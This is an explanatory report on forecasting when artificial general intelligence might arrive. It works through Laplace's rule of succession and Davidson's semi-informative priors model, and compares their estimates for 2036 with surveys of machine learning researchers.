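# AGI timeline estimates from the rule of succession, compared with surveys of machine learning researchers

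## What these forecasts estimate, and why 2036

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a computer system, or a collection of systems, that could do more or less all the thinking work people do. It has been one of the main aims of AI research since the field began, by most accounts at a conference at Dartmouth in 1956. Researchers have no agreed way to measure how close they are to AGI, so forecasters have used several methods to estimate when it might arrive.

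Succession-style models forecast AGI using almost no information about AI. They start from the rule of succession, French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace's formula for the chance that the next attempt at something succeeds, given how many earlier attempts succeeded and failed. If every year of AI research counts as a failed attempt to build AGI, the formula gives a chance of success for next year and, by extension, for any run of years.

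The fullest treatment is *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021), a report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. It estimates the probability of AGI by the end of 2036 at about 20% using Laplace's rule unmodified, about 4% after giving the first year of research a far lower chance of success, and about 8% using a weighted combination that also counts researchers and computing power.

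Surveys of machine learning researchers give a very different impression. Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed people who publish at the top AI venues, and its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the 2024 round. In that round, the estimated date for a 50% chance of "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), a concept close to AGI, was 2042, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report.

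The 8% and 50% estimates refer to different years and different targets, and they rest on what people knew at different dates. Either estimate may be badly wrong, but the size of the disagreement isn't clear from the figures alone.

### The outside view and the inside view

A forecast can take an inside view, based on the details of the case, or an outside view, based on the record of similar cases. A family planning a new kitchen takes the inside view if they list the jobs, such as moving a pipe and tiling the wall, and add up the days, which perhaps come to five weeks. They take the outside view if they ask their neighbours and learn that most kitchens on the street took about three months. The neighbours' kitchens are the reference class, the group of cases that the forecaster treats as comparable.

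The outside view allows for problems that no list would include, such as a tiler not turning up. But it ignores things the family may know. If the builder finished half the work last week, the street's average is a poor guide to the finish date.

Davidson takes the term "outside view" from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow*. In his thought experiment, someone goes into isolation in 1956 and receives a message once a year. Each message gives the researcher-years and computing power that have gone into AI, and says that AGI does not exist yet. Davidson asks what this person could reasonably believe in 2021 about AGI in the years ahead. The messages don't describe what AI systems can do or how they work, and Davidson deliberately leaves out the question of what percentage of the way to AGI the field has come.

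*Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), an explanation of Davidson's report by Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, contrasts the report with a forecast by Ajeya Cotra that takes an inside view of the same question. Cotra roughly assumes that computing power is the main bottleneck, and estimates how much of it would be needed to train a sufficiently powerful model. If that assumption about how AI works is wrong, her forecast will be wrong too. Davidson's approach avoids this particular risk but uses less information.

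The method still requires judgement, because there are no earlier AGIs to count and someone has to decide what AGI resembles. Davidson's own reference classes include ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is explicitly trying to build, and technologies that transformed work and society. His reviewers suggested others, including hard business problems and ancient dreams such as immortality, teleportation, turning lead into gold cheaply and flying to the moon. Most of those dreams remain unachieved, so a forecaster who groups AGI with them will start from a much lower probability than one who groups it with well-funded engineering projects. Davidson acknowledges that different people using his framework would arrive at different results.

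### Probabilities that depend on "no AGI so far"

The percentages in Davidson's report are degrees of belief, not physical chances of AGI. They describe how confident a reasonable person should be on limited evidence. Such beliefs change as evidence comes in. A prior is the probability someone holds before taking a piece of evidence into account, and a posterior is the probability afterwards. A conditional probability is the probability of one thing assuming another is true. Here, the assumption is nearly always that AGI has not arrived by some date.

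A made-up case shows why that date matters. At the end of 2020, a forecaster considers two hypotheses. Either AGI is easy, and each year of work has a 1 in 10 chance of producing it, or it is hard, and the chance is 1 in 100. She has no idea which is true, so she gives each a prior of 50%. The chance of AGI over the sixteen years from 2021 to 2036 is 81% if it is easy and 15% if it is hard. Her forecast for AGI by the end of 2036 is the average, 48%.

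Six years pass without AGI. The chance of six failures in a row is 53% (0.9⁶) if AGI is easy and 94% if it is hard. The failures fit the hard hypothesis better, so she shifts towards it. Her posterior at the end of 2026 is 0.53 / (0.53 + 0.94), or 36%, for the easy hypothesis and 64% for the hard one. Over the ten years left before the target date, the easy hypothesis implies a 65% chance of AGI and the hard one just under 10%. Weighting these by her posterior gives a 30% chance of AGI by the end of 2036.

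Her probability for the same event by the same deadline has fallen from 48% to 30%, and she has changed her mind only as her own prior required. Most of the drop comes from the shorter window, which alone would have taken her to 37% had she stayed at 50% on each hypothesis. The rest comes from what she learned from the failures. Anyone who quotes her 48% as a current forecast at the end of 2026 is using an outdated number.

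Succession-style models work the same way, with a whole range of possible yearly chances in place of two. In full, the quantity that Davidson estimates is

pr(AGI by 2036 | no AGI by the end of 2020) = 1 − pr(no AGI in 2021 | none before) × … × pr(no AGI in 2036 | none before)

where the upright bar means "given that". He states the condition once, in a note, and then shortens the whole thing to "pr(AGI by 2036)". It is a sensible abbreviation in a long document, but it makes the condition easy to lose. When Epoch AI wrote out the same product a year later, its first factor was 2022 instead of 2021, and the headline figure beside it was still 8%. One year makes little difference to the result. Six years make more.

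Davidson's use of the word "prior" can also confuse readers. He calls his result a semi-informative prior, although it already takes account of all the failures up to the end of 2020, and he concedes in another note that it is technically a posterior as well. The label makes sense because he means the figure as a starting point, to be revised up or down with evidence about how AI systems work and how quickly they are improving. In the made-up case, the forecaster learned only that six years had passed without AGI. A real forecaster who lived through 2021 to 2026 also saw what happened in AI during those years, which a calendar-year model cannot take into account.

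### Two targets with different bars

Davidson defines AGI as a computer program, or a collection of narrower ones working together, that is at least the equal of "any human" at "virtually any cognitive task" and costs no more than paying a person to do the work.

The AI Impacts surveys use HLMI instead. According to the wording reproduced in the LessWrong post *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, HLMI exists when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. This is a higher bar than Davidson's definition of AGI in nearly every respect. "Every task" includes plumbing and nursing as well as tax law, while Davidson's definition covers only cognitive tasks, and only virtually all of them. HLMI also requires machines to be better and cheaper than people, while AGI requires them only to match people at the same price. The possible exception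 is Davidson's phrase "any human", which could mean the best human at each task, a harder standard than an ordinary worker.

Apart from that wrinkle, a world with HLMI already has AGI in it, so AGI is the easier of the two to reach. Anyone who gives HLMI a 50% chance by 2042 should therefore give AGI at least 50% by then. Putting both forecasts on Davidson's definition can only widen the gap between the survey and the succession-style models, so the mismatch in definitions doesn't explain why they disagree.

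Survey respondents may not reason so consistently. In the same 2024 survey, the 50% date for the automation of every occupation fell 56 years after the date for HLMI, and Portfolio reports that the researchers who ran the survey could not clearly explain why the gap was so large. The same term can also mean different things in different surveys. In an older survey that Open Philanthropy relied on in 2016, "high-level machine intelligence" meant a system able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human, which is a much easier standard than the current one.

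In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) define AGI differently again, as systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level across a wide range of domains. They conclude that unclear definitions explain some of the disagreement among forecasters, but that a lot remains when they share a definition and the same information.

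Epoch AI lists among the drawbacks of Davidson's succession-style framework that it is insensitive to small changes in the definition of AGI. If the definition changes from "virtually any cognitive task" to "every task", the count of failed years since 1956 stays the same. The forecast changes only if the forecaster gives the harder goal a lower starting probability, and the framework gives little guidance on how much lower.

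### Where the year 2036 comes from

Nothing about AI picks out 2036. The date is 2016 plus twenty.

In May 2016 Holden Karnofsky, who led Open Philanthropy's work, was preparing to make the risks of advanced AI one of its major priorities and wanted to say how soon it might arrive. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) put the chance of "transformative AI" within the next twenty years at 10% or more. He called that view moderately robust and said he was highly confident only that a thorough investigation would put the chance at 1% or more. A later Open Philanthropy note restates the claim as a chance of at least 10% by 2036. Davidson, who paraphrases it slightly more strongly as "more than 10%", chose the same year so that readers could compare his result with Karnofsky's.

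The two men reached their estimates by very different routes. Karnofsky had looked at surveys and trends in computing but found relatively little to go on, and he thought most survey respondents were answering off the cuff. He gave more weight to long discussions with a few technical advisers about recent progress and the hardest problems left. Outsiders could hardly check this inside view, since it rested on what he called "a large number of undocumented conversations". An outside-view estimate of roughly the same thing was a reasonable test of whether his 10% was far off.

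The two forecasts differ, however, in both target and window. Karnofsky defined transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or greater than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. He regarded this as a mostly less demanding target than AGI, because systems that were superb at scientific research and mediocre at everything else could qualify. His twenty years began in 2016, and Davidson's sixteen began after four of them had passed without success. If one spreads a 10% chance evenly over the years 2017 to 2036 and then removes the first four, 8 points remain out of a possible 98, or about 8%, which is Davidson's central figure. The match is partly luck, since Karnofsky gave 10% as a minimum and never said how he would spread it over the years, but it does show that Davidson's 8% does not contradict Karnofsky's 10%.

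### A chance by a given year, or a year for a given chance

A full forecast of AGI is a rising curve that shows the probability that AGI has arrived by each year. Model-based forecasts usually report the probability for a chosen year, as Davidson's does for 2036. Surveys usually report the year when the probability reaches a chosen level, typically 50%. The year when it reaches 50% is called the median year, which is 2042 in the survey. One of these figures alone isn't enough to work out the other.

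Two forecasts with the same median, 2042, can give different chances of AGI by the end of 2036. If the yearly chance is constant from the start of 2025 and the cumulative chance reaches 50% at the end of 2042, the chance by the end of 2036 is 37%. A bell-shaped curve centred on 2042, with a standard deviation of five years, implies about 12%. A planner with a 2036 deadline would draw quite different conclusions from these two forecasts. The median shows only that the chance by 2036 is no more than 50%.

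Epoch AI reports Davidson's combined estimate as about 6% before 2030, about 11% before 2050 and about 20% before 2100. The model behind the 8% reaches 10% around 2044, and its median, which is the figure to compare with the survey's, falls after 2100. The published dates from the two sources nearly match only in the early 2040s, when the researchers' answers give 50% for the harder target and Davidson's curve gives about 10% for the easier one.

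## Laplace's rule applied to AI research since 1956

The 20% estimate comes from Laplace's rule, which he illustrated with the sunrise problem. The problem is to find the probability that the sun will rise tomorrow, given only that it has risen on each of the N days so far.

The share of past days on which the sun rose is a poor estimate of the chance that it will rise tomorrow, because the share is 100% after only three days, and three sunrises are too few to make anyone certain of a fourth. Laplace instead assumed that the sun has the same unknown chance p of rising every day. He gave p a uniform prior, which treats every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely. Before the first day, the chance of a sunrise is the average of these values, or 50%.

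Each sunrise then counts against the low values of p. If the true value is p, the probability of N sunrises in a row is pᴺ, so pᴺ is the weight that each value should have after N days. Tomorrow's chance is the average of p under those weights:

pr(sunrise tomorrow | N sunrises so far) = ∫ pᴺ⁺¹ dp / ∫ pᴺ dp = (N + 1) / (N + 2)

where both integrals run from 0 to 1. After three sunrises the chance of a fourth is 4/5.

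The formula also gives the share of days with a sunrise in a record that starts with two extra days, one with a sunrise and one without. Davidson, who credits the idea to the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, calls these extra days virtual observations. They keep the estimate from reaching 0% or 100%, and they matter less as real days accumulate.

### Sixty-four failed years

For AGI, the outcome that keeps repeating is failure. Davidson counts 64 failed years between the Dartmouth conference in 1956 and the end of 2020, and assumes that every year has the same unknown chance of producing AGI. The rule then gives a 65/66 chance of another failure in 2021, which leaves 1/66, or about 1.5%, for success. If 2021 also fails, the record grows to 65 failures and the chance for 2022 is 1/67. By 2036, the sixteenth year, it is down to 1/81. The chance that all sixteen years fail is

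65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81 = 65/81 ≈ 0.80

because each denominator cancels the numerator after it. The chance of AGI by the end of 2036 is therefore 16/81, or 19.8%.

Davidson's report ends this product with 81/82, which gives seventeen factors for sixteen years and a result of 65/82 instead of 65/81. Both fractions round to 0.8, so the slip doesn't affect his 20%.

The same cancellation gives the median year. The chance that the next m years all fail is 65/(65 + m), which falls to one half when m is 65, at the end of 2085. The rule therefore gives even odds that the wait from now on will be longer than the wait so far. The cumulative probability of AGI passes 10% in 2028 and 25% in 2042, but it doesn't reach 75% until 2215 or 90% until 2605. The average wait is infinite because the rule allows for extremely small values of p.

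These figures depend heavily on the start date. Davidson's estimate of the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 rose to 43% when he moved the start date to 2000, roughly when enough computing power to match a human brain became affordable, and fell to 7% when he moved it back to 1800. He warns readers not to trust either number, because both rely on the 50% chance that the rule gives to the first year.

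### An earlier version of the argument

People were using this argument informally before Davidson's report. *My personal cruxes for working on AI safety* (Buck Shlegeris, 2020), the edited transcript of a talk to a Stanford student group, describes an urn from which God draws a ball every year. If the ball is white, humanity gets AGI. Nobody knows the proportion of white balls, but after about sixty years without one, the chance for the next year is 1 in 62.

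Shlegeris put the chance over the next fifty years at around 40%, though his assumptions give 50/111, or 45%. He didn't think the argument was especially strong, but he found the rule useful for checking wild predictions, such as a 50% chance of nuclear war within three years. He also tried counting years of work by individual researchers instead of calendar years. This cut the median wait from about sixty years to ten or less, because the field had grown so much. His own estimate was about 70% within fifty years, mainly because many more talented young people were going into AI than a decade before.

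Shlegeris also raised a problem case for the rule. People have tried to summon demons for perhaps 5,000 years, and the rule gives them about a 1% chance of succeeding in the next fifty. A uniform prior gives no weight to the possibility that p is exactly zero, so the rule can't lead anyone to conclude that something is impossible, however long the record of failure. Davidson's combined estimate addresses this by assigning some probability to AGI being impossible.

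### The chance of success in the first year

Davidson thinks 20% is too high, mainly because of what the rule implies about 1956. With no failures yet, N is zero and the formula gives 1/2. A forecaster using the rule at the start of AI research would have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving within a year and a 91% chance within ten years (1 − 1/11). But people already knew in 1956 that ambitious research projects rarely succeed in their first year. The Jeffreys prior, another standard way of expressing ignorance, is only slightly better, giving 82% for the first ten years.

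The 64 failures so far have corrected only part of this optimism. The uniform prior gives a 1% probability that the yearly chance of AGI is below 1 in 100, and a 0.1% probability that it is below 1 in 1,000. After 64 failures, those probabilities have risen to 48% and 6%. Someone who suspected in 1956 that AGI would take many centuries would have put much more than 6% on a yearly chance below 1 in 1,000, and the failures since then would have given them no reason to lower that estimate. Under Laplace's rule, the failures are the only grounds for doubting that AGI will arrive next year. To correct this, Davidson lowers the first-trial probability, which builds in some doubt from the start.

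For yearly trials counted from 1956, Laplace's 20% is about as high as the forecast for 2036 can go because, as Davidson points out, the failures impose a cap. If the single virtual success is kept, raising the first-year chance from 50% to 99% leaves the forecast at 20%. Any change to the first-year chance that substantially affects the forecast must therefore lower it.

The rule's record is also poor. It gave only a 1 in 65 chance that 64 years would pass without AGI. This doesn't prove the rule wrong, but it counts against the rule when a forecaster compares it with more cautious ones, as Davidson does in his combined estimate.

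A reader who commented on the report online defended the rule, partly by arguing that a high chance of early success may not have looked absurd at the time, since the proposal for the Dartmouth conference predicted a significant advance from ten people working for one summer. Davidson replied that he wasn't sure the participants would have put the chance of success as high as 50% within one year and over 90% within ten, and that they would have been wrong to. He had listed some of the best examples of quick and dramatic technological progress, and even those took more than fifty years on average, without counting the many projects that failed.

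The reader also suspected Davidson of counting the same evidence twice. People know that AGI is "highly ambitious" partly because 65 years of work haven't produced it. A forecaster who lowers the starting probability because the goal is ambitious, and then lowers the forecast again because of the failures, may be using the failures both times. Davidson answered that the description would have been fair in 1956, since AGI would automate nearly all labour. But he accepted that knowing about the failures might have influenced his choice of starting probability, and that if so, the probability he chose was too low. Anyone choosing that number in 2021 would probably struggle to rule this out.

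Finally, the reader argued that the two forecasts hardly differ. If one rules out AGI before 2028, Laplace's rule gives about a 10% chance of AGI by 2036, close to Davidson's 8%. However, Davidson calculated the 8% by ruling out AGI only up to the end of 2020. He replied that if he ruled it out up to the end of 2028, his figure would fall to about 4%.

Issawiki's *Laplace's rule of succession argument for AI timelines*, a short wiki entry, defends the rule differently, using the example of a newly finished tower. The rule gives the tower a 50% chance of collapsing within a year, which is a silly forecast for anyone who knows how long other buildings have stood. The entry argues that the forecast would be reasonable, though wrong, for someone who had never seen a building, because any other method would also go wrong with so little data. This is a fair defence of the rule as a description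 of complete ignorance, but it gives less support to the 20% estimate, because AI forecasters have seen many other research projects and know how long those took.

### The choice of a year as the unit

Davidson also objects that the rule gives different answers depending on how the forecaster divides up time. Nothing about AI research makes a year the natural length for one attempt. If each attempt lasts two years, the first ten years contain five attempts, and the chance of AGI in that decade is 5/6, or 83%. If each attempt lasts a month, the decade contains 120 attempts, and the chance is 120/121, or 99%. The rule gives the first attempt a 50% chance however short it is, so a forecaster who counts in months must start with a 50% chance of AGI in the first month.

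The same reader replied that the length of a trial stops mattering after a few decades of failure, and gave an example where yearly and daily trials both produced about 10%. Trial length also makes little difference to the calculation for 2036, given no AGI by the end of 2020.

| Length of one trial | Chance of AGI in the first ten years | Chance of AGI by the end of 2036, given 64 years of failure |
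|---|---|---|
| Two years | 83% | 19.5% |
| One year | 91% | 19.8% |
| One month | 99% | 20.0% |
| One day | over 99.9% | 20.0% |

The forecasts for 2036 agree because the two virtual observations have little influence next to dozens or thousands of real ones. The rule of thumb in Davidson's report is that dividing trials more finely makes a negligible difference if there are more than five before the forecast and more than five during the period it covers.

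Davidson therefore agreed with the reader about 2036, but he didn't withdraw the objection. He pointed out that the choice of unit stops mattering only after so much time has passed that the rule would have made AGI very likely to have arrived already. He saw the disagreement over the early years as a sign of a general flaw in the rule, which gives the first trial a 50% chance of success however a trial is defined. The problem goes away if the forecaster chooses a first-trial probability that suits the length of the trial, with a much lower one for a month than for a year.

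### A version that needs no unit

In *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, Sevilla and Erdil (2022) remove the dependence on the unit of time without choosing a first-trial probability. They imagine two seismologists estimating the chance of another decade without an earthquake in a region that has had none for ten years. Ada treats the decade as a single trial and gets 2/3. Byron treats it as ten yearly trials and gets 11/21, or 52%. The more finely they divide the decade, the closer the answer comes to one half.

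Sevilla and Erdil drop trials altogether. In their version a success can come at any moment, at a constant but unknown rate, and the prior on that rate has the same form whether one measures it per day or per century. (The prior is proportional to one divided by the rate.) If there have been S successes in a period of length T, the chance of none in a further period t is

(1 + t/T)⁻ˢ

For AGI, S is zero and the formula fails. Any number to the power of zero is 1, so AGI would be certain never to arrive. This happens because the prior puts unlimited weight on rates close to zero, and a record without any successes does nothing to reduce it. Sevilla and Erdil therefore add one virtual success, much as Laplace's rule does, and recommend

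pr(no success in a further time t | none in time T) = (1 + t/T)⁻¹ = T / (T + t)

They support this by taking the limit of Laplace's own rule. If the period T is divided into n equal trials, the further period t contains nt/T of them. By the same cancellation as before, the chance that all of these fail is (n + 1) / (n + 1 + nt/T). As n grows, the two 1s become negligible and the fraction approaches T/(T + t). In their appendix, which sets T to 1, the denominator of this fraction mistakenly begins with a 2 instead of a 1, but the limit is the same. They also derive the formula from a prior in which the chance that success first comes after k steps is proportional to 1/k².

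With T = 64 and t = 16, the chance of no AGI by the end of 2036 is 64/80, so the chance of AGI is 20%. The median falls after another 64 years, at the end of 2084, one year earlier than with yearly trials.

This curve is a Pareto distribution, a type with a very long tail. In *Predicting AGI*, Fallenstein and Mennen (2013) had already proposed a Pareto distribution, partly on the basis of Laplace's rule, but to predict when researchers would have a clear idea of how much work remained before AGI, rather than when AGI would arrive. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute announced their work in MIRI's *New Paper*, which quotes the practical conclusion that a Pareto distribution gives more reason to concentrate on short-term strategies than a less skewed distribution with the same median. This is because a Pareto distribution puts more probability in the early years. For AGI, the time-invariant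 rule puts 20% of the probability in the first 16 years, while a bell-shaped curve with the same median, 64 years away, and a standard deviation of 20 years puts less than 1% there.

The time-invariant rule keeps Laplace's assumption that the chance of success never changes. A reader of Epoch AI's explanation of Davidson's report objected that this is reasonable only over periods much shorter than the whole history of attempts to build something. Davidson agrees that the assumption is unrealistic. To see how much it matters, he compared his framework with models in which researchers must complete several steps to build AGI. In those models, the yearly chance of success starts very low, rises to a peak and then slowly declines. After a few decades it was within a factor of two of the chance in his framework, because the models contain no information about how many steps are left and only one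 might remain. This is somewhat reassuring, but a factor of two could still mean a 10% chance instead of 20%.

Sevilla and Erdil remove the objection about the unit of time but acknowledge that the objection about early optimism remains. After the first year of AI research, their formula would again have given a 91% (10/11) chance of AGI in the next ten years. They warn that the rule is a poor guide when there is good reason to expect a long wait, unless the record is long enough to outweigh that expectation. A 64-year record outweighs an initial guess that AGI would take a decade or two, but not a guess that it would take five hundred years. When such background knowledge is available, Sevilla and Erdil recommend including it in the prior, as Davidson does.

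## Davidson's calendar-year model

Davidson generalizes Laplace's rule into a family of rules with four adjustable inputs, so that the forecast can include background knowledge. Laplace's rule is the case where those inputs take particular values.

### The four inputs

The first-trial probability is the chance of success a forecaster would give the first trial before anyone has tried. It can be written as 1/N, where a larger N means a harder project. The number of virtual successes, v, sets how quickly the estimate falls as failures accumulate. Failures are counted from the start date, and the trial definition determines what counts as one failure. Laplace's rule applied to AGI uses N = 2, v = 1, a start date of 1956 and one trial per calendar year. Davidson starts with calendar years but also tries counting researchers and computing power, which gives higher forecasts.

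In place of Laplace's two virtual observations, Davidson adds v virtual successes and v(N − 1) virtual failures, so that successes make up 1/N of the virtual record. After n real failures, the share of successes in the whole record, real and virtual, is

pr(next trial succeeds | n failures so far) = v / (vN + n) = 1 / (N + n/v)

With N = 2 and v = 1 this is 1/(n + 2), which is Laplace's answer.

The formula's prior for the unknown probability p is a beta distribution, a curve whose height at each value of p is proportional to pᵛ⁻¹(1 − p)ʷ⁻¹, where w is the number of virtual failures. When v and w are both 1, the curve is flat, as Laplace assumed. Each failure adds 1 to w, and the result is still a beta distribution, which keeps the arithmetic simple. Statisticians had generalised Laplace's rule in this way long before Davidson, but he found no earlier work that also treated the start date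 and the definition of a trial as adjustable.

He uses one virtual success for most of his results. The chance that the next trial fails is then (N + n − 1)/(N + n), the chance that the one after it also fails is (N + n)/(N + n + 1), and so on. Each numerator cancels the denominator before it, as in Laplace's rule, and the chance of success somewhere in the next m trials is

pr(success within m more trials | n failures so far) = m / (N + n + m − 1)

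Before any failures (n = 0), the chance of success reaches one half when m = N − 1. A forecaster who chose N = 300 in 1956 would therefore have given AGI even odds of arriving within 299 years.

### The estimates for 2036

With n = 64 and m = 16, the formula becomes 16/(N + 79).

Davidson prefers values of N between 100 and 1,000, with 300 as his best guess. The resulting probabilities are 16/179 (8.9%) for N = 100, 16/379 (4.2%) for N = 300, and 16/1,079 (1.5%) for N = 1,000. His summary rounds them to 9%, 4% and 1%.

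| N | Median date, as seen from 1956 | Chance of AGI within the first 100 years | Chance of AGI by the end of 2036, given none by the end of 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (Laplace) | 1957 | 99% | 20% |
| 50 | 2005 | 67% | 12% |
| 100 | 2055 | 50% | 8.9% |
| 300 | 2255 | 25% | 4.2% |
| 1,000 | 2955 | 9% | 1.5% |
| 3,000 | 4955 | 3% | 0.5% |

The highest calendar-year estimate in Davidson's summary is 12%, which uses N = 100 and a start date of 2000. With that start date, only 20 failures count against AGI, and the formula gives 16/135. Brain-scale computing power became affordable around 2000, but it would still have cost $1 billion.

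Davidson's preferred first-trial probability is 1/300, or a third of 1%, which gives a 4% chance of AGI by the end of 2036. Epoch AI mistakenly gives the first-trial probability itself as 4%, which would mean N = 25 and a forecast of about 15%.

The 64 years of failure have little effect on the 4% estimate. If the yearly chance of AGI had stayed at 1/300 instead of falling with each failure, the chance over sixteen years would be 5.2%, about one percentage point higher. Nearly all of the drop from Laplace's 20% comes from choosing N = 300 instead of N = 2.

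Davidson argues that sceptics who think AGI is very unlikely by 2036 because decades of attempts have failed are relying on weak evidence. Within his framework, a forecast well below 5% requires the belief that AGI would have looked like a project of many centuries even in 1956. The record does little to settle whether that belief is right, because 64 straight failures were likely either way, with a probability of 61% if N is 100 and 94% if N is 1,000.

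### A median in 2383

At the end of 2020, with N = 300, the chance of AGI within m more years is m/(363 + m). It reaches one half when m is 363, which puts the median at the end of 2383.

In 1956 the same forecaster would have put the median at 2255. Sixty-four years of failure pushed it 128 years later, because each failure takes a year and adds another year to the median remaining wait. However long the project goes on without success, the median remaining wait will be at least as long as the time already spent.

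The cumulative chance of AGI passes 10% in 2061 and 25% in 2141, but it doesn't reach 75% until 3109 or 90% until 5287. Under the model, the chance as of 1956 that 10,000 years of effort would not produce AGI was 3%. Using half a virtual success instead of one raises that chance to 12%.

This long tail comes from the prior on p. When N is 300 and v is 1, the prior gives a 3% probability that the yearly chance of AGI is below 1 in 10,000, and each year without AGI makes such low values more credible. Davidson has no strong intuitions about such small chances and finds these figures broadly acceptable. The low values hardly affect the forecast for 2036, but they do mean that 2383 shouldn't be read as the date around which AGI is likely to arrive, since the model gives no century much more probability than the centuries next to it.

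### Evidence for the first-trial probability

The forecast depends heavily on N, so it is only as good as the reasons for choosing N. Davidson lists four reference classes that AGI belongs to, estimates a suitable first-trial probability for each, and weights the estimates by relevance. He chose these classes because he could get a meaningful number out of them, so they may not be the most relevant ones. He calls all the arguments fairly weak and thinks a reasonable person could differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more in either direction.

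Davidson gives most weight to ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is explicitly trying to build. His supplement *Don't rule out AGI in the first 100 years of trying* counts a technology as feasible if a large proportion of experts think it will eventually be possible and a reasonable proportion think it may be possible within decades. AGI meets this standard, although some AI researchers consider it unrealistic. The supplement also cites forty organisations that were actively researching AGI.

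Davidson lists 11 ambitious research projects in this class that succeeded, with a median completion time of 75 years. Because science has a good record in fields as different as medicine, transport and energy, he thinks AI research should not be given a very low chance of achieving one of its central aims within a century. He sets the minimum at more than 3% within 100 years, which keeps N below about 3,000. A conservative estimate of 25% within 100 years gives N = 300, and an optimistic one of 50% within 50 years gives N = 50.

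Davidson uses another class, technologies that scientific fields were trying to build in 2020, to check whether a first-trial probability for AGI is too high. If AGI gets a certain probability because a serious field is working on it, other technologies with serious fields behind them should get a similar one, and together these probabilities shouldn't imply an implausible rate of invention. Davidson supposes that ten transformative technologies are under development and expects fewer than 0.5 of them to arrive in ten years. Each one then has a yearly chance of less than 1 in 200, from which he gets an upper bound of 1/100 on the first-trial probability. (The two figures are consistent if the fields have already failed for about a century, since 1/(100 + 100) is 1/200.) If he expects fewer than 0.25 arrivals, the bound falls to 1/300. He thinks this check is highly relevant in principle,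 but he has very little trust in the numbers because it is hard to say which technologies belong on the list.

Davidson also looks at how often any technology has transformed work and society. He assumes that this has happened twice, and spreads the chance of another such event over history in proportion to each year's technological progress. AGI can't be more likely than a transformative technology of any kind, so this gives another upper bound, 1/130. People sometimes dismiss AGI because its effects would be too large to be realistic, and this reference class quantifies that objection. Davidson finds it somewhat informative, but concedes that no past development may have had an impact comparable to AGI's.

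The best data concern mathematics. AI Impacts studied how long it had taken to resolve notable conjectures that were not chosen for difficulty, and found that an unsolved one has about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in the next year of research. Davidson gives mathematics the least weight of the four because he doubts that proving a theorem is much like building AGI.

Davidson combines these figures by judgement instead of a formula. He arrives at a range of 1/1000 to 1/100 and prefers the upper half. If he has to name one number, he chooses "~1/300, perhaps higher". He thinks anything below 1/3000 or above 1/50 would be difficult to defend.

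The upper end of this range is better supported than the lower end. There are several arguments against a high first-trial probability, but the main argument against a very low one is the record of ambitious technologies. The upper bounds of 1/100 and 1/130 are compatible with 1/10,000, and the mathematical conjectures count for little. Anyone who doubts that AI research resembles the fields on Davidson's list therefore has little reason to rule out values below 1/1000.

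### How the choice of examples could bias the result

The 11 projects all succeeded, because a list of famous achievements leaves out fields where researchers gave up or are still trying. The typical length of 75 years therefore applies only to successful projects, and most attempts may never succeed.

Taken at face value, the list's median of 75 years would imply N = 76 and a 10% chance of AGI by the end of 2036. Davidson acknowledges the selection bias and tries to adjust for it in his conservative estimate. He also thinks AGI may be unusually ambitious. N = 300 is a fairly large adjustment, since it lowers the chance of success within the first 75 years from 50% to 20%.

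Whether it is large enough depends on how many comparable projects fail. If two in five eventually succeed, and the successful ones take as long as those on the list, half of the successes come within 75 years, which gives the same 20%. But if only one in ten succeeds, the chance within 75 years is 5%, N rises to about 1,400 and the forecast for 2036 drops to about 1%. Davidson has no count of failures to show which case is more realistic. He would like to see a list of goals as central to their fields as AGI is to AI, with the share that researchers achieved. He also suggests testing his method on technologies that people in 1920 expected to be important in the twentieth century.

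Whoever compiles the list must also decide when each project began. Some of Davidson's reviewers suggested measuring from a technology's conception to its realisation, such as computers from Charles Babbage to Alan Turing, or flight from the ancient Greeks to the Wright brothers. By that measure flight took more than two thousand years, but it took far less if one counts only the period of serious engineering. Davidson counts AI from when a research field formed, so the comparison will mislead unless the other projects are counted from the same stage.

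*Report on Semi-Informative Priors*, the blog post from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) that accompanied the full report, says Davidson tried to limit the problem by deliberately including some reference classes that suggest high probabilities and some that suggest low ones. This guards against a lopsided list, but it also makes a middling answer likely, since the person choosing has to judge in advance which classes are high and which are low. Epoch AI likewise warns that the choice of reference classes makes a very big difference to the result.

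### Why virtual successes and the start date matter less

The number of virtual successes represents how sure the forecaster is of the initial estimate. If N is 100 and fifty years of work fail to produce AGI, the yearly chance falls from 1/100 to 1/150 with one virtual success, to 1/105 with ten, and to 1/600 with a tenth of one.

Davidson rejects both extremes. Fifty failures are not very surprising when the yearly chance is 1 in 100, so they shouldn't cut the estimate by a factor of six. A hundred failures are somewhat surprising, with a probability of about 37%, so they should lower the estimate below 1/110, the result of using ten virtual successes. A forecaster could justify using ten only with evidence from many closely similar projects. Davidson prefers values between 0.5 and 1, and chooses 1 partly because it makes N easy to interpret.

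The forecasts for 2036 vary much less than one might expect from this.

| Virtual successes | Start date | N = 100 | N = 300 | N = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1956 | 6.4% | 3.6% | 1.4% |
| 1 | 1956 | 8.9% | 4.2% | 1.5% |
| 2 | 1956 | 11% | 4.7% | 1.5% |
| 1 | 2000 | 12% | 4.8% | 1.5% |
| 1 | 1945 | 8.4% | 4.1% | 1.5% |
| 1 | 1650 | 3.3% | 2.3% | 1.2% |

The formula 1/(N + n/v) shows why. The start date affects only n, so for a given N, the start date and the number of virtual successes change the result only through n/v. Halving the number of virtual successes doubles n/v from 64 to 128. With N = 2, that nearly halves the chance for 2021, from 1/66 to 1/130. With N = 300, it changes the chance from 1/364 to 1/428. Moving the start date to 2000 more than doubled the forecast for 2036 under Laplace's rule, to 43%, but with N = 300 the same move adds about half a percentage point.

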